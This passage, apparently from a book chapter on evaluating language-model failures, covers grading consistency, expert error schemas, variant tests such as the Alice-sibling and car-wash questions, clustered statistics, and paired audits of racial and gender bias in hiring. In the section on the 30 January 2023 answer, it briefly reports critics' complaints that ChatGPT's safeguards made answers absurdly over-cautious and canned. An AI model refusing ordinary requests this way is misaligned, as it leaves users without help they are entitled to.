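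A few disputed grades can matter a lot when the measured change is small. The critic gave six examples, five graded as failures and one as flawed. If all six had counted as successes, GPT-3's success rate in 2020 would have been 49% instead of 45%, close to the 50% that Davis and Marcus reported for the newer version in 2022.

The grading rule also seems to have become stricter between the two years. In 2020, GPT-3 sometimes repeated part of the prompt, and Marcus and Davis did not count this against it because it didn't show a failure of understanding. In 2022, Davis and Marcus used a "strict scale", on which a significant stylistic error ruled out a success. The change may have hidden some of the newer version's improvement. Graders can avoid this by writing down the rule in advance and grading both sets of answers together, without knowing which model wrote which.

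### What experts overlook

Raters can also miss a failure because they aren't looking for it. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced scientists and engineers judged a system's answers to questions about research papers. The experts had written both the papers and the questions, so they were well placed to spot mistakes. They first commented freely on the answers, then reviewed them again using a list of 34 questions about specific kinds of error.

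In the free comments, all ten experts noticed that the system had misunderstood something in a paper. Only one noticed false citation details, such as invented authors or page numbers, and only one set out to check the citations. With the list, eight more experts found such errors according to the paper's table, though its text gives only five. A catalogue built from the free comments would have made invented citations look like one of the rarest failures. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the experts may not have known that models invent citations, and that they lacked the time to check every reference.

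Prompting raters to look for an error can also lead them to see it where it isn't, which may partly explain what went wrong with Beesetty's original inspector. This is less of a worry for citations, because anyone can look up the reference. Raters have a much harder time checking whether a model "noticed" a detail before dropping it.

A list also has gaps. The experts' free comments pointed out invented equations and false technical claims, which Martin-Boyle and colleagues had not yet identified as separate kinds of error. Because they had asked for free comments first, they could add both kinds to their list afterwards.

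A rater's background also affects how they describe errors. While developing the categories, two domain experts and a model developer described the errors in 68 answers. They used 49 different descriptions, only 20 of which were used by both the experts and the developer. One answer about testing a set of microphones left out the main early test. The developer noted that it lacked crucial information, while an expert also saw that it got the order of events wrong.

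The study was small, its experts all came through one NASA research centre, and it used Mixtral, an older open model, so its figures are weak evidence of how often current systems invent citations. The change in what the same people noticed is more likely to apply to other catalogues, because few contributors check every part of an answer.

### What a taxonomy is good for

A taxonomy can be useful even when its percentages are unreliable, for example as a checklist. The list of 34 questions helped the experts in this way, but they found it tiring, so a checklist needs to be short.

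Categories can also organise evidence scattered across many studies. Song and colleagues classify reasoning failures both by the kind of reasoning involved, such as formal logic or everyday social judgement, and by whether the weakness is fundamental to the models, limited to one application, or a matter of inconsistent answers to slightly different prompts. A researcher can use this to find related work or a neglected combination. It wouldn't matter much if a study fitted in two places, because the categories aren't being used to count failures.

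Categories can also help developers choose a remedy. Martin-Boyle and colleagues separate incorrect answers from incomplete ones because incorrect answers need checking against the source, while incomplete ones may need a better search of it. They also suggest that software could check citations, leaving experts to judge whether an answer missed a paper's main point. *The Architecture of Errors* gives an example of a remedy that may cover several categories at once, which is letting a model run Python code. A developer considering this feature may not need to settle which of two overlapping categories each error belongs to.

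Sorting all failures by the same rules can also show how failures change with conditions. Liu and colleagues found that redesigning the tools in a particular way tended to make different models fail in the same way. For example, when they merged all the tools into one, many models got stuck after making calls that the software rejected. Part of the overall pattern follows from how the categories are defined, since a model can mishandle a "transaction" only if the tools require one.

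A catalogue can support all these uses by giving each entry every label that fits and recording the labels' definitions and the name of whoever applied them. Later readers can then sort the entries by a different rule. Beesetty could discover the effect of the order only because the inspector had recorded its evidence for each category separately.

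## Turning one failed question into a test

To find out why Larkspur miscounted the Fridays in October 2027, the tester who caught the error has to guess at a cause and then ask questions whose answers could show the guess to be wrong. Filing the error under "arithmetic" names it but doesn't explain it.

October 2027 has five Fridays and most months have four, so Larkspur may have trouble when a weekday falls five times in a month. Variants of the question would ask about other weekdays that fall five times, such as Fridays in January 2027 or Tuesdays in March 2027. Control questions would ask about weekdays that fall four times, such as Fridays in November 2027. The tester would ask each question perhaps 20 times and report a separate error rate for each.

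If Larkspur passed the controls and failed the variants, the results would fit the guess, but they would also fit a model that always says "four" without counting. Asking Larkspur to list the dates would help separate the two explanations.

### Alice's brother

Alice has some brothers and some sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is his sister too.

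Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, turned this question into a test, which they first published in May 2024. In its four variants, Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters, 2 sisters and 4 brothers, 4 sisters and 1 brother, or 4 brothers and 1 sister. They paired each variant with several different instructions, including one to think carefully, and ran each pairing at least 30 times on each model. GPT-4 had 60 runs per variant.

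GPT-4 was right 48% of the time on average, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4o 59%. Most other models scored below 40%, and many never gave a right answer. But GPT-4's average describes its behaviour poorly, because its accuracy depended on the numbers in the question. It was almost always wrong when Alice had 4 sisters and 1 brother, and almost always right when she had 4 brothers and 1 sister. A single posted example could therefore have made GPT-4 look either incapable of solving the problem or reliable at it, depending on which version was posted.

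When GPT-4 got the 4-sister variant wrong, it answered "four", leaving Alice out. Asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer would therefore not have helped.

The control questions used similar families but didn't ask about the brother's sisters:

| Question | Alice's siblings | Right answer | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many sisters does Alice's brother have? (the main problem) | 4 sisters, 1 brother | 5 | Seeing that Alice is one of her brother's sisters |
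| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | 2 sisters, 5 brothers | 5 | Seeing that sisters share their brothers |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | 4 sisters, 1 brother | 5 | Adding the two numbers |
| How many girls are there in total? | 4 sisters, 1 brother | 5 | Counting Alice as a girl and adding her |

Models that had failed the main problem did well on the controls, and the large differences in accuracy between variants mostly disappeared. The question about siblings is an especially close comparison, because it has the same opening sentence and the same answer as the variant that GPT-4 nearly always failed. GPT-4 answered it correctly in all 60 runs, so its difficulty wasn't in reading the numbers, adding them or producing the answer "five". The question about girls makes it unlikely that models had missed that Alice is female.

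The remaining possible source of error is seeing the family from the brother's side. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude more broadly that the models can't recognise the same structure when the details change, but the controls better support the narrower conclusion. The controls also have to rule out other explanations for each model separately. NuminaMath-7B, a small model trained for mathematics, had widely varying results on the question about girls too, so the controls can't rule out that it has trouble counting Alice as a girl.

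The four variants don't show why GPT-4's accuracy varied so much, because they differ in both the numbers and the order in which brothers and sisters are mentioned. The variant that GPT-4 failed mentions sisters first, and the one it passed mentions brothers first. Asking about every pair of numbers in both orders would separate the two effects.

The temperature, 0.1, may also have exaggerated the swings. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers. If the right one has a 40% chance at temperature 1, it has about a 2% chance at 0.1, while a 60% chance becomes about 98%. A modest change in probability can therefore take a model from failing almost every time to succeeding almost every time. Nezhurina and colleagues say that other settings gave the same main pattern, but the size of the swings may still depend on the temperature.

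Publishing the problem then made the test harder to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the Alice problem, answered all four variants correctly almost every time. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but badly on a new version that included both. In one example, Alice has 3 sisters, her brother Bob has 6 brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. To see whether training on the published problem could produce this pattern, Nezhurina and her co-authors trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of it. The model had answered almost none of the original variants correctly before training. Afterward it got nearly all its answers right on most of them, but it still did badly on the new version. Training on leaked questions could therefore explain Claude's results, but the experiment doesn't show whether it did.

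Models trained to reason at length did better on average, but their accuracy still varied between versions of the problem. DeepSeek-R1 solved 80% of the problems from a hard school mathematics competition, but it correctly answered a version of the Alice problem about friends only 59% of the time. These scores are out of date, since the leading models in the study are from early 2025 or earlier.

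### The car wash question

In February 2026, a question about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash spread online. Like the Alice problem, it depends on an unstated fact. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces the question to a post on Mastodon, whose author had tried it on ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral and got the answer "walk" from all four.

In Wunderlich's test of 53 models, with ten runs per model, 424 of the 530 answers (80%) were "walk". Five models answered "drive" all ten times, 33 never did, and 15 gave both answers. The viral claim therefore held for most answers but not for every chatbot. Of the 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose "drive", and only seven models did better.

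The first round used one run per model, which overstated the accuracy of Perplexity's Sonar and understated that of GLM-4.7. Sonar gave the right answer, "drive", in the first round but "walk" in all of the next ten runs. GLM-4.7 gave "walk" at first but "drive" in six of the next ten. Sonar's one right answer also relied on the bizarre argument that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres.

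The rate depends on the prompt as well as the model. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times without other instructions, and it never answered "drive". When Jo gave it the role of an expert adviser and told it to set out the situation, task, action and result in turn, it answered "drive" 17 times. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a follow-up with Sonnet 4.6. With the four-step instruction alone, the model answered correctly in all 100 runs. With the same instruction inside a longer prompt, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 runs for one such prompt and 6 of 20 for another.

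All these runs concern one question. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used variants of that question to find out whether it reveals a wider weakness. They first tested the most obvious possible cause, the short distance, by measuring how strongly seven open models favoured "walk" over "drive" at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The distance shouldn't matter, because the car has to be at the car wash. But in every model the preference for walking weakened as the distance grew, much as it did in a control question about going out for coffee. Six of the models favoured "walk" at shorter distances and switched to "drive" somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

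The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured "drive" at every distance. In the control question, it had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving may have been enough to produce the right answer about the car wash.

Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions. In one version of each pair, an unstated requirement rules out the tempting option. In the other, a small edit removes the requirement. One pair, for example, replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. A model that always chose the cautious option would get every question of the first kind right and every question of the second kind wrong. They ran each version seven times on ten models in July 2026. These are the results for four of them:

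| Model | Chose the cautious option when it was needed | Chose it when it wasn't needed | Difference (percentage points) | Right when, as at the car wash, something had to be at the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 87.6 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 18.4% | 81.6 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 61.0 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 41.0 | 28% |

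Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of the ten models on the first column alone. It came fourth on the difference between the columns because it often applied a requirement that was no longer there. A test containing only variants of the original failure would not have revealed this error.

The last column shows that the viral question did point to a particular weakness. GPT-5.4 correctly answered every question about other kinds of requirement, but fewer than half of those in which something had to be at the destination. Marina Danilevsky, a scientist at IBM, had said that the car wash question no longer worked because models had learned it. That may be true of the original wording, but in July the ten models still said "drive" only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted. Newer models have since overtaken several of these, so the figures describe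 the middle of 2026.

### Whether the variants are harder

A variant may introduce a new difficulty. If it does, a drop in accuracy might result from the rewriting and be weak evidence about the suspected cause.

The objection applies to some of the Alice variants. In a harder version, Alice belongs to one circle of colleagues and Bob to another, and Matilda belongs to both. The question is how many female colleagues Matilda has. Only the number of Alice's female colleagues changes between variants. OpenAI's o3-mini answered correctly more than 90% of the time when that number was 1, and less than 10% of the time when it was 6.

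Nezhurina and colleagues treat these variants as equally difficult because the same formula gives the answer. But a solver has to notice that Matilda is already among Alice's female colleagues. If Alice has only one female colleague, it must be Matilda. If she has six, it is easier to mistakenly count Matilda as a seventh. The variant with six may be harder for people as well, and giving people both variants would be a simple way to test this.

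Li and colleagues had this problem in their first set of 500 questions. One question asked about getting a car washed before a road trip the next day. Its partner asked about collecting a gift card from the car wash for a friend's birthday. The second version removes the need for the car, but it also changes the errand, the reason for it and the length of the question. Only four of the 100 such pairs they checked were close enough in length and wording to meet the standard they later adopted.

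For the 100 new pairs, they limited the difference in length to two words. Five raters answered each version, and at least four had to agree on the best option. Two other people compared the versions side by side to confirm that only the intended fact had changed. These checks removed 41 of the 141 candidates. One of the rejected scenarios has the same number as the car wash question in the earlier set. Its rejection isn't surprising if only 71.5% of people say "drive", since the rule required 80% agreement.

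To test whether extra words confuse the models, they also added an irrelevant clause to each question, such as a remark about the colour of the couch's cover. Accuracy changed by no more than 2.3 percentage points for any model. A clause of the same length that stated the hidden requirement raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points. The irrelevant clause had little effect, so this gain must have come from stating the requirement rather than from the added length.

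The versions without the requirement are still somewhat harder than the originals. Raters found them slightly less natural and chose the cautious option in about 10% of them, compared with errors in 3.5% of the originals. The models chose it in 12% to 39%, so even the best model did worse than the raters, but only slightly. The comparison also favours the raters somewhat, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to decide which questions to keep.

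### Many answers to a few problems

Variants and repeated runs quickly produce many answers. Beesetty's 2,316 records, for example, came from only eight problem templates. Answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less information about other problems than the same number of independent answers would. Statisticians call such a group a cluster.

Suppose a test has K problems, with the same number of answers to each, and p_k is the share of right answers on problem k. The overall score is the average of these shares:

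p̄ = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_K) / K

If the problems are a random sample of some wider kind, the standard error of that average is

SE = √[ Σ (p_k − p̄)² / (K(K − 1)) ]

The formula uses the differences between problems, and the total number of answers doesn't appear in it.

Say that a model answers eight problems 100 times each. It is right 90% of the time on four of them and 10% of the time on the other four, so its average is 50%. Each problem is 0.4 away from the average, and the standard error is

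√[ (8 × 0.4²) / (8 × 7) ] ≈ 0.151

or about 15 percentage points. Treating the 800 answers as independent would give √(0.5 × 0.5 / 800), or less than 2 points.

The effective sample size is the number of independent answers that would give the same standard error. Here it is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.151², or about 11, so the 800 answers estimate accuracy about as precisely as one answer to each of 11 unrelated problems. Asking each problem 1,000 times would hardly change this. Spreading the same 800 answers over 80 problems would cut the standard error to less than 5 percentage points, if the new problems varied as much as the old ones.

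If the tester wants to know only how the model does on these eight problems, the standard error is about 1 point, and more runs would reduce it. The larger standard error applies to claims about this kind of problem in general.

Nezhurina and colleagues calculate the uncertainty for each variant from its repeated runs. This is the right method for a statement such as "GPT-4 nearly always fails this variant", but it can't show how GPT-4 would do on other family puzzles. Their 240 runs of GPT-4 with a single instruction cover four versions of one puzzle. They added several related puzzles but still call the lack of diversity a key limitation.

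Li and colleagues accounted for clusters by repeatedly drawing 100 scenarios at random from their 100, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result each time. For GPT-5.4, the difference was 61 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 52 to 70. Treating the model's 1,400 answers as independent would have given an interval of about 57 to 65, less than half as wide.

### From many failures to a pattern

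Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, had a language model, instead of a person, guess the causes of failures from a large number of examples. They studied CLIP, a program that many image generators use to turn text into a list of numbers before drawing. If CLIP gives two sentences nearly the same numbers, the generator will draw nearly the same picture for both. When the sentences mean different things, such as a table with a few cups and a table with many, at least one picture must be wrong.

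This let them find failures without drawing any pictures. Their software searched two large collections of sentences for pairs that CLIP treated as nearly identical but a separate language model treated as different. They gave 150 such pairs at a time to GPT-4 and asked what general kinds of failure the pairs had in common. GPT-4 proposed 14 patterns, including ignoring the word "not" and confusing numbers or positions in space.

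A proposed pattern is a guess until it predicts new failures. Tong and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write 82 new pairs from each pattern's description and counted how many CLIP also treated as nearly identical. Twelve of the 14 patterns produced failures in at least half of their new pairs, and seven produced them in at least 75%.

They repeated the exercise with sentences relevant to self-driving cars, and the results separate the strong patterns from the weak one clearly:

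| Proposed pattern | New pairs that CLIP confused |
|---|---|
| Negation | 100% |
| Differences in time | 100% |
| Positions in space | 100% |
| Differences of quality | 96.3% |
| Attributes of particular objects | 41.0% |

A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean the weakness is imaginary, because the description may be too vague to produce good examples. For the patterns that GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5 all proposed, the average success rate was 80.2% with GPT-4's descriptions, 83.3% with Claude's and 69.5% with GPT-3.5's.

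GPT-4 might also have described these weaknesses from its training alone, without using the examples. To check, Tong and colleagues asked language models for patterns without showing them any failures. The models produced only 2 of the 14, and the average success rate was 29.3%, so the collected failures had clearly contributed something.

CLIP's confusion matters to users only if it causes errors in the generated images. Tong and colleagues checked the output of five image generators by hand and found errors on 80.0% of the new pairs, compared with 20.5% of pairs from a baseline method. The descriptions are therefore a good way to produce failures, though ordinary users would see fewer errors because GPT-4 wrote the pairs to cause them.

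The patterns also depend on which collection the software searches. The pattern about time came only from the collection of image captions, and the one about numbers came only from the other collection. A language model could also look for patterns in a catalogue of chatbot failures, but it would be unlikely to find one that no contributor had come across.

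## Turning one biased answer into a comparison between groups

In December 2022, Steven Piantadosi posted a short Python program that ChatGPT had written. He had asked it for a function to check whether someone would be a good scientist, based on a description of their race and gender, and the function favoured white men.

Anyone can see the stereotype in that answer without reading a second one. Unequal treatment, or a disparity, is a difference between what two groups get, so one answer can't show it. To find out whether ChatGPT would rate a Black woman below an equally qualified white man, someone would have to ask it about both. (An employer who ran the program would be treating applicants unequally, but that is a fact about the program.)

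ChatGPT was asked for a function that judges people by race and gender alone. Such a function has to discriminate unless it gives everyone the same result, so the group it favoured is more informative than the fact that it discriminated. If ChatGPT had picked one of four races and one of two genders at random, one function in eight would have favoured white men. Repeating the request 50 times in new conversations and counting which group each function favoured would show whether the choice was consistent.

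A disparity can also exist when every answer is harmless. The OpenAI study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for ideas for "ECE" projects. The letters can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering, and ChatGPT sometimes assumed one and sometimes the other. Either guess is reasonable, but the proportions differed when the researchers changed the user's name. That difference disappeared when they changed "5" in the request to "some".

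Nobody would post either of those answers as a failure, so a catalogue built from screenshots will tend to contain many stereotypes and few disparities, regardless of which does more harm.

### The answer of 30 January 2023

People disagreed about what ChatGPT's later reply to the same prompt meant. In *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures*, Borji reported that the 30 January 2023 version pointed to education, experience and hard work instead of race and gender, and took this as a sign that ChatGPT was becoming less biased. Marcus and Davis called the patched reply "largely canned" and complained that the new safeguards made some other answers absurdly over-cautious.

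The new answer fits both accounts. It shows that ChatGPT could now decline this request, which is an improvement for anyone who makes it. Someone would have needed to test the old and new versions on many differently worded requests to show that ChatGPT had become less prone to stereotypes.

A refusal to write the function is even weaker evidence about unequal treatment, because a model can refuse and still give one of two identical CVs a lower mark. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models that passed explicit tests of bias still showed stereotyped preferences when they compared two candidates.

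Repeating a proper comparison later doesn't reveal what the developer changed, either. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examines how fairness audits of hosted models go out of date. In that study, the outputs alone were not enough to tell whether a company had changed how it ran a model or had quietly replaced the model behind the same name.

### How a paired test works

The usual way to look for a disparity comes from economics. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent made-up job applications to employers in Boston and Chicago, some with typically white names and others with typically Black names. Applications with white names received 50% more callbacks.

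With a language model, the tester can show the same application to the same "employer" twice, changing only the name. Suppose someone wants to know whether Larkspur, the imaginary model that miscounted the Fridays, recommends men for interviews more often than equally qualified women. The test has five steps:

1. Choose one outcome in advance, such as "yes" or "no" to an interview.
2. Write each application in two versions that differ only in the name, and draw the names from long lists.
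3. Send each version in a new conversation, with the same settings.
4. Count the pairs in which the two versions got different answers.
5. Work out how often chance would produce a split that uneven, and allow for the number of groups compared.

Say that the tester uses 1,000 applications and gets these results:

| | Woman: yes | Woman: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man: yes | 520 | 70 | 590 |
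| Man: no | 40 | 370 | 410 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

Larkspur recommended 59% of the men and 56% of the women, a gap of 3 percentage points. The gap comes entirely from the 110 split pairs, because in the other 890 the man and the woman got the same answer. If gender made no difference, each split pair would be as likely to favour the woman as the man. McNemar's test measures how far the split of 70 to 40 departs from that:

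χ² = (|70 − 40| − 1)² / (70 + 40) ≈ 7.6

Chance would produce a value at least this large about 0.6% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 5 points, so Larkspur probably favours men, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

A split pair isn't evidence of bias by itself. If the tester sent the man's version of every application twice, random variation might still produce 80 split pairs, about half in each direction. Keita and colleagues ran a small check of this kind by repeating identical requests. In the example, someone who posted one of Larkspur's split pairs at random would have a 36% chance of choosing one that favoured the woman.

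Testing many groups creates more chances for a false alarm. With ten independent comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, a fair model has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons. If the Larkspur result were one of ten, the threshold would be 0.5%, and the result, at 0.6%, would narrowly miss it. The tester still couldn't conclude that Larkspur is fair and would need more applications to find out.

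An audit may also find no disparity because it was too weak to detect one. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) used a good check for this, planting disparities of known size in part of its data and testing whether its method recovered them.

Names suggest age, class and nationality as well as gender. If the tester used only one man's name and one woman's name, the 3-point gap might be due to those two names and have little to do with gender. *Auditing a Moving Target* used 36 names and treated the answers for each name as a cluster, like repeated answers to one maths problem. The precision of a comparison between men and women then depends heavily on the number of names.

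### Hiring audits that disagree

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this kind of test on 14 models. They took about 6,000 real job postings and made four pairs of fictitious candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. These are the results for four of them, with 24,024 pairs each:

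| Model | Release | Only the white candidate got "yes" | Only the Black candidate got "yes" | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | 2.12 in favour of white names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 in favour of Black names |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | 0.14 in favour of Black names |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | 1.60 in favour of Black names |

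The row for GPT-5.4-mini shows how examples can mislead. The model favoured the white candidate in 871 split pairs and the Black candidate in 904. Chance would easily produce that difference, so the audit found no clear racial preference. But someone could publish the 871 pairs, all genuine and each with identical qualifications, as evidence of bias against Black applicants, and an opponent could respond with the other 904. Even GPT-3.5-turbo, which clearly favoured white names, favoured the Black candidate in almost a third of its split pairs.

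After correction for the number of models, seven of the 13 models released since 2023 favoured Black names, and none favoured white ones. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations and suggest that changes in the later stages of training caused it, though their audit couldn't test this. The finding about recent models is solid for this prompt, but the earlier generation consists of a single model, which answered "yes" for 91% of applicants and so screened out very few.

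They found a similar pattern for gender. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 other models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. One of those ten results was not statistically significant after correction. Several earlier audits had similar results. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes one that covered 22 models and 70 professions and found that nearly every model favoured women.

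Keita and colleagues got the opposite result when they asked about pay. They wrote twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, both in the role of a regular recruiter and in that of a senior expert. The average for men was higher in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

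In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o-mini recommended women for interviews more often than men, by 1.85 points. In the other study, acting as a regular recruiter, it estimated that men would earn $899 more than women. These results are compatible, because a model could recommend more women for interviews and still expect them to be paid less.

The two studies also changed different things. To make their CVs realistic, Keita and colleagues varied pronouns, titles such as Mr and Mrs, and descriptions as well as names. One woman's CV called her "understanding" and a "people manager", while her male counterpart's called him "technical" and a "technical lead". A recruiter might reasonably pay more for a technical lead, whatever the person's gender.

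To separate the effect of gender from the effect of wording, the researchers gave both versions of 300 CVs the same descriptions. The man's name, title and pronouns then raised the estimate in three of the four models when they played the regular recruiter, but in only one when they played the senior expert. The masculine descriptions raised it in all eight cases. Where the effect of the name, title and pronouns was clear, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the original gap. The original gap therefore combines a response to gender with a response to wording that often accompanies gender. Both can affect real applicants, but only the response to gender is a difference in how a model treats two otherwise identical people.

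The form of a question can affect a model's answer as much as the group a person belongs to. Vohra and Ravikiran varied only the names in cases about hiring, lending and urgent medical care, and chose their analysis before collecting the data. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Whether people were rated one at a time or ranked against each other affected the results about as much as race and gender did.

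These audits support conclusions about a particular model, decision and way of asking, rather than a general statement such as "language models discriminate against women" or its opposite. An employer who plans to use a model also needs to know about that particular case.

### Comparing answers to real users

Most people don't use chatbots to screen job applicants. Eloundou and colleagues looked for differences in how ChatGPT treats its users, whose names it may know from earlier conversations or a profile. They took 1.1 million requests that people sent between late 2023 and early January 2024 and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. The requests covered 66 tasks, such as writing a story or a cover letter.

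Another model, GPT-4o, then compared pairs of answers and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. At first the researchers told GPT-4o which answer had gone to which group, and it labelled nearly every difference as harmful. It often gave the same pair the same label after they swapped the groups, which is contradictory. They got better results by hiding the groups and having GPT-4o match each answer to the group that would stereotypically receive it.

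Eloundou and colleagues also had to allow for chance. Suppose ChatGPT reads "ECE" as education half the time and engineering the other half, for women and men alike. In 25% of random pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another 25%, it will be the other way round. They therefore subtract the second rate from the first, which gives zero here. If women got education 60% of the time and men 40%, the two rates would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The net rate would be 20%, the same as the difference between women's and men's education rates.

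For the newer of the six OpenAI models, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% on a random sample of chats and below 1% on every task. For the older GPT-3.5-turbo, the rate exceeded 2% on requests for a story. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of the answers.

A difference too small for any user to notice can still show up across many chats. GPT-4o judged that the answer to the woman used simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. But its judgements about simple language correlated only moderately with people's (0.48), so human readers might have produced a result even closer to 50%. Its ratings of gender stereotypes were more reliable (0.86). For stereotypes about Hispanic users, the correlation was only 0.34, so the low rates for race are less certain.

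The study also tests whether training reduces bias, and its test is better than the "good scientist" prompt. Before the last stage of its training, GPT-4o-mini answered the question "What is 44:4" with a remark about adults and infants when the user was Melissa, and one about chromosomes when the user was Anthony. The finished model told both of them that 44 divided by 4 is 11. However, Eloundou and colleagues warn that "one cannot draw conclusions from one or two responses". They also compared four models before and after that stage on a selection of tasks, and found that gender bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards.

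OpenAI tested its own products with its own model as the judge, and outsiders can't repeat the study because the chats are private. The method also changes only the name, so it won't detect, for example, whether ChatGPT gives worse answers to people who write in less fluent English.

### Tests made of stereotype sentences

Developers often measure bias with ready-made test sets, many of which don't compare the treatment of two people. In one item from the test set StereoSet, the model completes a sentence saying that girls are more ___ than boys, choosing from "soft", "determined" and "fish". "Fish" is included to detect models that answer with nonsense. Either of the other words makes a sweeping claim about girls, so it is hard to say which answer an unbiased model should give.

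In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Su Lin Blodgett and four co-authors audited four such test sets. The faults they found, as summarised in *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025), included items that confused race, culture and nationality, and items with errors of logic or grammar. These faults affect what a score means. If one sentence in a pair is about Norwegians and the other is about Black Americans, a model's preference could reflect nationality or race. If one sentence is also ungrammatical, the model may prefer the other for that reason alone.

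The mix of groups in a test set can also differ from that in the population. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) found that RedditBias, a collection designed to surface hateful language, concentrates on groups often harassed online. The paper recommends using it as a stress test rather than as a representative sample of the population.

Even a well-written item may have little to do with what people use models for. To test this, Lum and colleagues first used a standard exercise. They gave models the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and recorded the probability that the next word was male or female. They did this for 40 occupations, half with mostly male workers and half with mostly female ones. They then had the models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary customers and short passages for people learning English, all about the same occupations, at least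 30 times for each.

A single bedtime story about a male engineer isn't biased, since engineers can be men. Thirty stories in which every engineer is a man and every nurse a woman do show a pattern. Lum and colleagues described such patterns with three scores. Neutrality is the average size of the gap between the male and female shares for each occupation, skew is the average male share minus the female share, and stereotype is the share that matches the occupation's majority minus the share that doesn't. Three imaginary models show how the scores differ:

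| What the model writes | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the majority gender for the occupation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always a woman | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| A man or a woman, half the time each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second model is as far from neutral as the first but has no tendency to match stereotypes, so "less biased" means little unless the tester says which score it refers to.

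Across seven models, the ranking from the standard exercise poorly predicted the rankings from the realistic tasks. The nine correlations between them ranged from −0.39 to 0.57 and averaged 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The model that looked least biased on the standard exercise was never the least biased on the corresponding realistic task. Lum and colleagues could run the realistic tasks on nine models, and these tasks didn't predict each other well either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18.

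Seven models are too few to show that the tests are unrelated. A correlation between two rankings of seven has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate relationship. There is also about a one in four chance that nine random picks would all have missed the least biased model. The models are now old, and Lum and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check how closely their tasks match real use. Their more cautious conclusion still holds. Nobody has shown that the standard exercise predicts bias in these tasks, so a publisher choosing a model for children's stories should count the characters in the model's stories.

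### Whether to record a single offensive answer

One argument for recording even rare offensive answers is that the rate makes no difference to the person who reads one. Comparisons between groups can also miss this harm. A chatbot that gave women and men demeaning answers equally often could score zero on Eloundou and colleagues' net measure. Single reports can also bring quick results. Marcus and Davis credit examples like the "good scientist" function with forcing OpenAI to act.

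One argument against collecting single biased answers is that people often provoke them deliberately. Piantadosi asked for a program that judged people by race and gender, which few users would do by accident. Often only the person who provoked such an answer sees it, until they post it for thousands of others. Public pressure over single answers may also push developers towards canned refusals, which do not help an applicant whose CV gets a lower mark. Collectors may also search harder for insults to some groups than to others, so the catalogue will partly reflect their interests.

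These are good reasons to record the prompt with the answer and not to treat the number of entries as a rate. They are weaker reasons to leave the answer out, because developers can't fix a problem they don't know about. One prompt and one output are enough to support a claim that a model produced a stereotype. For a claim of unequal treatment, the entry should include both versions of the prompt, the number of pairs the contributor tried, and how many of them favoured each group.

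## Estimating how often a failure occurs

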